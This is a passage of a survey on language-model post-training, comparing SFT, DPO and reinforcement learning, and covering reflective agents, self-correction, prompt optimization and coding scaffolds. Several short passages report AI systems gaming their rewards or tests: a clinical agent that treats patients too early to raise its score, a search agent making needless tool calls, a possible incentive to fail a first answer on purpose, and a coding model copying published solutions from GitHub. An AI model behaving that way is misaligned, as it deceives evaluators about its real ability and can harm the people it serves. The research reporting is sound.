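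To measure the gap, they trained models from the open Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of updates. The offline version trained on human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

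Swamy and colleagues then examined five explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence against it as the full answer |
|---|---|
| The policy's own responses are more informative | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons |
| DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Almost three times as much online data barely helped |
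| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one model's responses |
| Reward models generalize better to new text | They did, but they were also better on familiar text, which this does not explain |

None of these tests rules an explanation out completely, and several factors may contribute.

### Why checking may be easier to learn than producing

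Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. If the reward follows a simple rule, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

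Two results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out comparisons less accurately when their reward had to be a sum over tokens, as in DPO. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

The researchers also predicted that the advantage of online training would vanish on tasks where checking is as hard as producing. They tried two:

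- **Two-word summaries.** A response this short requires almost no planning, so writing it should be about as easy as judging it. A round of online training after DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point.
- **Summaries scored by ROUGE-L.** To predict this measure of word overlap exactly, a reward model would have to know the human-written summary, and a policy with the same knowledge could simply copy it. Online training added nothing, although another pass of DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

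Both predictions were correct, but the second result has another possible explanation. A reward model without access to the human-written summary may predict ROUGE-L poorly, and training against poor predictions would not help either.

Every policy in these experiments began with SFT, so the experiments help explain why reinforcement learning is useful after SFT but do not test whether SFT is necessary.

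### Memorizing and generalizing

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a well-known comparison from January 2025, gave SFT a bad reputation. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". After a shared SFT stage, one copy received more SFT and another received reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

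| Task with changed rules | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning modestly improved the model's navigation under the new rules, while further SFT nearly eliminated its ability to navigate under them. But Chu and colleagues still needed some SFT. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker could not extract an answer from. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a model that had received too much SFT.

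Later work traced much of SFT's failure to the training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They then gave the models new instructions, such as "1 means up", but scored the answers by the old ones. The success rate recovered almost to its training level. The models had learned to play but ignored the instructions, which had never varied during training.

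When Lin and colleagues used random words for the four moves in the training prompts, SFT models could also follow new instructions. To solve harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or a fifth card, the models also needed demonstrations with a chain of thought. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning in these two games.

The amount of data also matters. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning trains on eight responses to each problem and SFT on one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct response per problem, but came close with 39,000 correct responses, the number that reinforcement learning had used. SFT matched reinforcement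 learning when it was also given 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of the steps in those responses were right. With the best mixture, in which 90% of the responses came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, SFT beat reinforcement learning.

When models give one response per problem, some of the difference in their scores may reflect the form of their answers more than their reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, guessing would give about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions it scored 1.1%.

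Both studies show that SFT can generalize, but neither shows that developers can do without reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their chains of thought from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same games, and most of the data in Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from an RL-trained model. In both cases, SFT transferred what a model had learned through reinforcement learning, as it did in the third stage of DeepSeek-R1's training.

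### Bugs that made SFT look worse

In 2025, several research groups proposed replacing the two stages with mixed-policy methods, which combine SFT and reinforcement learning in one run. Some methods alternate between the two, and others add their losses together. The groups reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of these reports relied on faulty baselines.

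Two software bugs were involved. To save memory, training programs often split a batch of examples into parts, compute the weight changes for each part, and add them up. With one memory-saving option, the widely used library DeepSpeed silently dropped the changes from every part except the first. Because of the second bug, OpenRLHF and other programs averaged the loss within each part and then averaged those averages. If one part has 100 response tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the shorter part counts ten times as much.

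The bugs lowered SFT's average score on six tests from 54.0 to 48.3, and the DeepSpeed bug caused most of the drop. The mixed-policy methods ran on different software without that bug, so the bug weakened only the baselines. The SFT baseline for one method, SRFT, also had poor settings.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 | 21.5 |
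| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |

The two columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable. The standard order led by 3.8 points on the Qwen model and 22.2 on Llama. With Qwen, even 50 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT, instead of 500, beat the mixed-policy methods on mathematics. But SRFT led on three tests outside mathematics, with an average of 62.5 against 59.9.

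Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, and Llama on much less. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reinforcement learning. With the mixed-policy methods, it started near zero and improved slowly because it had few correct answers to reinforce.

All the methods had access to the same demonstrations, which were DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 46,000 problems. The comparison by Limozin and colleagues is therefore strong evidence about how to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but it does not test whether the Qwen model needed the demonstrations.

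### Reinforcement learning without SFT on a new model

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) did test this. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Because they had done the pretraining themselves, they knew what was in the pretraining data and could change it.

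On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, it matched the full pipeline and beat SFT alone, although it used no worked solutions. Before that point, runs with some random seeds did not improve at all, and the reported results leave those runs out.

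The results also depended on how many worked solutions SFT used per problem. The main experiments used one. When Bansal and colleagues used all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem, SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best when the model had a single attempt, while SFT alone did best when it had 8 or 32.

Reinforcement learning without SFT did worse than SFT on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher overall than the smaller model but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining helped much more than increasing model size, and reinforcement learning alone then matched SFT.

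SFT also lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar results. Huan and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics often damaged other skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to where it started because it trains on the model's own responses, whereas SFT pushes the model towards text that someone else wrote.

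Bansal and colleagues also tried a mixed method. At each step, they computed an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update from the same weights, then applied the average. Among recipes with one demonstration per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 (success within 32 attempts) for every saved copy. It also avoided the losses on other benchmarks. However, its single-attempt accuracy was lower than that of SFT or reinforcement learning alone, so the abstract's claim that it was best "across metrics" is too strong.

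### How both results can hold

The two 2026 studies seem to give opposite advice, but they differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Limozin and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Finished base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | Mostly a 1-billion-parameter model at many stages of pretraining |
| Demonstrations | Long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | Usually one solution per problem from a public dataset |
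| Problems | Mostly competition mathematics | Grade-school mathematics, then competition mathematics |
| Main measure | Accuracy on one attempt | Accuracy with 1, 8 and 32 attempts |
| Alternatives to SFT then reinforcement learning | Mixed-policy methods | Each method alone, and averaged updates |

Whether SFT is needed first probably depends most on how hard the task is for the starting model. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen, as in the earlier example of three summaries. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics can already solve some grade-school problems, so it can begin without SFT. Llama's situation on competition problems was more like that of the 1-billion-parameter model on MATH. When successes are missing, SFT or more pretraining on relevant text can supply them.

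Bansal and colleagues found that the more problems a base model could solve when given several attempts at each, the better it did after reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore sample some answers from the base model before training and add SFT if correct ones almost never appear.

The demonstrations also differ in value. DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger than the two models trained on its solutions, so SFT on those solutions could teach methods that a 7-billion-parameter model might rarely find by itself. Demonstrations with one short solution per problem offer less to learn from.

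The choice of measure helps explain why results for mixed methods differ. Averaged updates improved results over 32 attempts but lowered them on a single attempt. Limozin and colleagues measured accuracy on a single attempt, and the standard order did better. A mixed method could do worse in their comparison and still be the better choice for a system that generates many answers and can check them.

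The findings on forgetting are also compatible. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the Qwen model that Limozin and colleagues trained scored 24.6% after SFT, about what guessing would give, and then 40.6% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have repaired some of the damage from SFT or taught the model to finish its answers in a form that the test could score.

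These explanations are plausible but untested in combination, because neither team repeated the other's experiment with its own models and data.

### New abilities or better odds

If reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, it may only make that model succeed more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

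A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, its chance rises to 90% on 60% of the problems and falls to zero on the rest.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
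| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve some of the problems. Researchers call this sharpening. Yue and colleagues measured much smaller losses than the one in this example.

Lucky guesses could also raise a base model's score over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such questions. They also found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outscored its base model at every number of attempts. SFT on a stronger model's text can therefore add solutions that reinforcement learning did not find.

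Bansal and colleagues got a different result. Applying reinforcement learning directly to their base models raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. When they used SFT first, it raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. They conclude that the preceding SFT causes sharpening.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. The number of attempts is a more likely reason. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while in Yue and colleagues' study the base model often overtook the trained model only after that. Bansal and colleagues also used weaker models, so many problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. A strong base model can solve most of a benchmark in a few hundred attempts, which leaves reinforcement learning little to add on this measure.

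The result may also depend on the training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* argues in its title for a 2026 curriculum approach, which changes the choice and order of problems during training.

To study what changes inside the solutions, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented an arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. They used SFT to train three versions of a small Qwen model to solve its problems, one working forwards from the start, one backwards from the result, and one either way at random. After SFT, all three solved about 80% of short problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then took the mixed version to at least 95%, while the forwards-only version stalled at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%.

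The mixed version had learned which method suited each type of problem and made fewer mistakes in carrying the methods out, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear. Whether this counts as "adding ability" depends on what the term means, since the model could reliably solve longer problems than any in its SFT data, but only with methods that SFT had taught it. For developers who use SFT, this favors demonstrations that solve similar problems in different ways.

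### When SFT leaves little to improve

More SFT can improve a model's score and still make it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes over the data. The longer training raised its score on MATH-500 from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the 32-pass model then gained much less from reinforcement learning, both in mathematics and on other tasks.

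The cause seems to be overconfidence. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.184 after 2 passes to 0.024 after 32. With almost all the probability on one token, the model rarely produces anything different, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to compare. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had also started from a lightly trained SFT model.

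Liu and colleagues propose a repair that averages the overtrained weights with those of the base model and then resets the parts most responsible for the overconfidence. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, change SFT itself, using the loss

L(π) = −Σₜ π_b(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_b is the model before SFT. This is the ordinary SFT loss with each token weighted by the probability that the earlier model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one with 0.01, so training makes fewer changes that conflict with what the model already knows. After reinforcement learning, models that had started this way scored up to 9.57 points higher than those with other forms of SFT. The disadvantage is that rare tokens may be exactly what a model needs to learn in a new field, so Wang and colleagues also offer a version that penalizes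 them less.

SFT can also nearly solve a task, leaving little to improve. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in simulated AI training jobs. A program scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Training | Hard tasks | New variants of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
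| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT alone | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the two kinds of hard task chosen for the main test, reinforcement learning added 0.22 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51), so the data are compatible with no gain. On new variants, it added 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68).

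The model's remaining mistakes help explain why. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not fully solved, its three test answers received identical scores, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning should help more when a model is right on some attempts and wrong on others.

This small study used one model, one training run and 60 steps of reinforcement learning. Its 1,200 demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks, and real demonstrations are seldom that good. In the mathematics experiments of Limozin and colleagues, reinforcement learning after SFT added 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama. Sagtani and Garg conclude that developers should measure the gains from reinforcement learning against the SFT model. In their own study, measuring against the base model would have attributed gains to reinforcement learning that came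 almost entirely from SFT.

### From mathematics to human preferences

Only Swamy and colleagues used preference data, and all their policies began with SFT, so none of these newer experiments compares RLHF with and without SFT. The closest evidence is still OpenAI's 2019 work with GPT-2, in which labelers preferred summaries from the model trained without SFT, although that model mostly copied sentences.

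The results from mathematics apply only partly to RLHF. The starting model matters in both kinds of reinforcement learning, but people can still say which of two poor answers is better when every attempt fails, so RLHF may be able to start from a weaker model.

On the other hand, a reward model like InstructGPT's, trained mainly on responses from SFT models, might incorrectly score a base model's rambling continuations. A developer who skips SFT would at least need to train the reward model on comparisons of the base model's own responses. The failed runs of Chu and colleagues show that a base model's responses can be hard to score even with an exact checker.

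The results on forgetting carry over least to RLHF. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT damaged a model's other skills and reinforcement learning did not, but in InstructGPT, PPO damaged reading comprehension more than SFT did. The two systems differed in size, algorithm and length of training as well as in the source of the reward, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may preserve a model's other skills, but that is weak evidence that RLHF will.

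## Agents trained to act and to reflect, 2023 to 2026

Most experiments on whether SFT must come first used mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent takes many actions before it receives a success or failure signal, and in a Reflexion loop it also writes a lesson after each failure. Reflexion relied on a model with fixed weights to write good lessons. From 2023 onward, researchers trained models to write better ones, and later trained agents to work without lessons in their context.

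### A trained writer of lessons

*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) kept Reflexion's loop but divided it between two models. The actor was GPT-3 or GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, read each failed attempt and wrote the lesson. The researchers trained only the smaller model, so the method suited developers who could use OpenAI's models only as an online service.

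A lesson is good if the next attempt goes better, so its reward is

r(x, y) = Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ

where x is the record of attempt i, y is the lesson, and G is the score of an attempt. If an answer to a HotpotQA question scored 0.4 for word overlap with the correct answer and the next attempt scored 1, the lesson in between earned 0.6. The actor ran at temperature zero, so most of the difference came from the lesson.

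Training then followed InstructGPT's three stages without human labelers. For HotpotQA, the researchers collected 3,383 lessons and ran SFT on the 1,084 that had a positive reward. They trained a reward model on pairs of lessons about the same failure, then used PPO to train the writer with that reward model. The table gives success rates with GPT-3 as the actor.

| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
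|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 34% | 63% | 33% |
| Reflexion, 1 retry | 42% | 77% | 35% |
| Retroformer, 1 retry | 48% | 98% | 34% |
| Reflexion, 4 retries | 50% | 84% | 35% |
| Retroformer, 4 retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

Training the model that writes the lessons clearly helped in ALFWorld, the household game. On HotpotQA, the final difference was four questions out of 100, and the loop still used the correct answers to determine when to try again. Results on WebShop hardly changed, as with Reflexion. Retroformer also generated several lessons after each failure and kept the one its reward model scored highest, so some of the gain may come from this selection rather than from the training.

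The correct answer to one HotpotQA question was a spin-off of the series *Teen Titans*, but the agent gave both the original and the spin-off. The untrained writer's lesson mostly repeated the steps the agent had already taken, while the trained writer's directed the agent to the spin-off.

### A trained reader of lessons

Zhou, Du and Li (2024) did the reverse in *Reflect-RL*. They trained the actor with reinforcement learning and kept the model that wrote the reflections fixed. Both models were copies of GPT-2 XL, a 1.56-billion-parameter model from 2019. The fixed model wrote a reflection before every action instead of after a failed attempt.

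Both models first went through SFT on examples from GPT-4. GPT-4 mostly acted well, so its reflections were mostly positive, and a model trained on them might approve whatever the actor did. The researchers therefore inserted random wrong actions and asked GPT-4 to explain each mistake and plan a recovery.

| Training | File search, easier | File search, harder | Taxi pickup | Taxi pickup and drop-off | ALFWorld |
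|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4% | 9% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 12% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, no reflections | 20% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 66% |
| Both, with reflections | 36% | 17% | 58% | 29% | 74% |

In ALFWorld, SFT and reinforcement learning worked only when combined, although the test covered just four tasks about picking up tomatoes. Reflections helped little there but a great deal in the taxi game, where a single invalid move ends the run. Some of that gain came from GPT-4's knowledge, which the small models acquired through SFT. But GPT-4 never completed a drop-off, so practice in the game must also have helped.

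The researchers also tried using one model both to act and to reflect, applying reinforcement learning only to its actions. This made its reflections much worse. The same kind of conflict between skills leads developers to train separate specialist models.

### Why examples of corrections were not enough

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that trains a single model to answer a question, review its answer without outside feedback and answer again. They first tried SFT on Gemini 1.5 Flash's own attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark. One dataset contained successful revisions, and another paired wrong answers with correct ones.

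The last two columns convert the published figures into the fix and break rates used earlier for self-correction.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| SFT on successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus pairs of correct answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
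| SFT on wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus pairs of correct answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

SFT on successful revisions taught the model to change answers but not when to leave them alone. Adding examples in which both the original and revised answers were correct made the model tend to keep its answers instead. In the fifth row, no revision changed a wrong answer to a correct one or a correct answer to a wrong one.

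Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the training examples contain an earlier model's mistakes, while in use the model must correct its own. In a coding test, a Gemini model trained by SFT on paired answers repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of another model's faulty programs, and one trained with SCoRe repaired 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs on HumanEval, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% for the SFT model and rose from 52.4% to 64.6% for the SCoRe model.

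The second cause is that a model can fit the training data by giving its best answer first and then changing almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had the same problem, because this strategy can get as much reward on the training problems as really correcting the first answer.

SCoRe discourages it in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for its second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first answer close to the base model's. This leaves mistakes to correct. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second answer's reward becomes

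r(y₂) + α · ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) )

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, fixing a mistake earns 3, keeping a correct answer earns 1, and spoiling one costs 2. In principle this could teach a model to fail first on purpose, but first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with the bonus and without it.

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the rise in second-answer accuracy minus first-answer accuracy, from −11.2 to +4.4. Part of the improvement in the second answer came from better first answers. A model trained to give a single answer reached 61.8%, just 2.6 points below SCoRe's accuracy after two answers. When that model revised its answers, its accuracy fell to 59.4%, which suggests that training for good first answers does not teach revision.

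With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. With the same total, SCoRe raised it by 10.5 points by sampling 16 answers, revising each one once and then voting.

### One reward for many steps

An agent's action is usually a whole message, such as a thought followed by a command. If the agent has context cₜ at step t, writes action aₜ and receives observation oₜ, the probability of a run with T steps is

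P(run) = π(a₁ | c₁) · P(o₁ | c₁, a₁) · … · π(a_T | c_T) · P(o_T | c_T, a_T)

Only the π terms depend on the model's weights. Tool results affect later choices by entering the context, but the model is not learning to write them. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training therefore increases

A · [ log π(a₁ | c₁) + … + log π(a_T | c_T) ]

where A is the advantage of the whole run. Because GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage, a failed run can make 19 sensible commands less likely along with the one that broke the code. Useful commands should appear more often in successful runs, so these errors partly average out over many runs, but long runs make the signal noisier.

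A single final reward can also favor a shortcut. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. The agent could request findings, each for a small penalty, before choosing a treatment. With a reward only for the outcome, GRPO often raised the average score by making the agent choose a treatment too early, sometimes after one question. In one case of severe abdominal pain, this agent requested only one of the four findings that the ideal policy requested.

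Giving agents extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved their results on diagnosis across three training runs. The diagnosis test contained only two dangerous cases, so it provides little evidence about those. When the extra reward was too large, agents asked unnecessary questions. Verma lists a related failure in which a search agent made far too many tool calls when its reward did not cover behavior.

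SFT on example runs usually comes first because without it an agent may never earn a reward. Suppose a task needs 20 commands and a base model formats each one correctly 80% of the time. Only about 1% of runs will have no format errors, and most of those may fail for other reasons. In almost every group, all the runs will then score zero, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. If SFT raises the rate per command to 99%, 82% of runs will have no format errors.

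Reflect-RL reduced this problem by giving the model a numbered list of valid actions, so that it only had to choose a number. It also rewarded the taxi agent for picking up a passenger, because drop-offs were too rare to learn from. Verma recommends a similar order for small training budgets, starting with SFT and then adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

### Training only on retrospections

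*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) uses written lessons like Reflexion's as training data. The agent attempts a programming task, reads the available feedback and writes an account of what mattered and what to do differently. Training then applies the ordinary SFT loss to that account, but not to the agent's actions, with the record of the attempt as the prompt. On the Django bug, the model would learn to write, after reading its failed run, that no fixed cutoff can satisfy the rule. The agent receives no written lessons on later attempts, so any benefit must come from the updated weights.

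The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 tasks that it solved in some attempts but not all, the kind of task that GRPO needs.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 23.9% |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0% | 25.3% |
| Retrospections only, 20 updates | 49.2% | 26.8% or 29.0% |

The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for the last score. The lead over GRPO on SWE-bench Verified is six tasks out of 500, too few to establish that the method is better. The difference in training time is more convincing. Training on retrospections reached 49.0% after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. A 9-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with retrospections, at 58.8% against 55.8%.

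Withholding the final test verdict made no difference to the score. This is consistent with the findings on intrinsic self-correction, because the agent could still see the results of tests it ran itself.

Light and colleagues also report learning on tasks the model had failed in all 64 initial attempts, which would usually give GRPO no signal. After training on one such task at a time, the success rate reached 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. These results are weak evidence of a new ability, because a model that already succeeded 1.75% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of failing 64 times in a row. A third task improved more clearly, from two successes in 64 attempts to a success rate of 12%.

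The wording of the retrospection prompt affected the agent's later behavior. When the agent was prompted to explain how it could have solved the task more directly, its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens, although nothing in the training penalized length. A wrong explanation could presumably affect behavior just as easily, and a developer could not simply delete it the way they could delete a note from Reflexion's memory.

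### Reflection that rewrites the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, applied reflection to the instructions that an agent uses on every task. Their method works as follows:

1. The program runs the current prompt on a few training examples and records the reasoning, tool calls, scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors.
2. A language model reads these records and proposes a new prompt.
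3. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, the program adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set.
4. The program picks the next prompt to revise from those that achieve the best score on at least one example.

The last step keeps prompts that are good at different things. On four tasks, it raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the best overall prompt.

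The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and gave GRPO 24,000 runs of the agent on each task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
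| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer runs. The largest gains came where the original prompt had left out the most. For the second search on HotpotQA, that prompt contained only an instruction to turn a question and a summary into a query. GEPA's version added that the query should find documents the first search had missed. GRPO had to learn this from scores alone, whereas GEPA's reflecting model could read written feedback. The two methods therefore differed in how much information they received as well as in where they stored what they learned. GRPO's training was also short, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs.

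Later results were mixed. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% in one optimization run. The new prompt restricted the output to the final answer and specified details such as exact values instead of decimals, so part of the gain came from matching the expected format. In *MAGE* (2026), a fixed chain-of-thought prompt scored 70.0% on a mathematics task with only 30 training examples, beating every reflective optimizer tested. GEPA tended to overfit to a few clustered failures.

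Some habits may be hard to change with any prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to use GEPA to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions about as often as people do. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no instruction better than the original.

An optimized prompt has the advantage that people can read it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) argues that this helps reveal when a system is exploiting its reward.

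### What a scaffold still adds

If training teaches a model to plan and check its work, the scaffold should have less to do. Results on SWE-bench Verified fit this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that leaves most decisions to the model, with more elaborate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in the minimal scaffold and 63.7% in its developer's own. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were 74.2% and 76.2%. The gap shrank from 11 points to 2, although settings such as the number of retries sometimes differed.

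With newer models, an elaborate scaffold may not outperform a simple one. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on engineering tasks for AI servers. In scaffolds built for each model, both worked faster than in mini-SWE-agent but cost more and solved slightly fewer tasks on average. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. The benchmark leaves little room for large differences in accuracy among the top results, since Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of its tasks in Claude Code and Kimi K3 solved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent.

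A poor scaffold can still make a capable model perform badly. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran o4-mini on 50 programming tasks at a low reasoning setting. The model solved 54% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for programming, at a cost of $259, but only 6% in a general-purpose scaffold, at a cost of $87. Spending does not explain the difference, because three runs in the general-purpose scaffold would cost about as much as one in SWE-Agent and would solve only 18% of the tasks even if each run solved a different 6%.

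Scaffolds also determine what an agent can access, and that access can raise its score without improving its skill. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

The parts of a scaffold differ in value. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment that began with little more than a command line and let a program improve the scaffold automatically. Long-term memory added 5.6 points to the score, tools added 3.3, and the code between model and tools added 2.2. The new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3 points. These figures do not separate planning instructions from the rest of the prompt, hold cost equal or isolate the effect of reflection, but they suggest that a trained model benefits more from stored information and better tools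 than from further advice on how to work.

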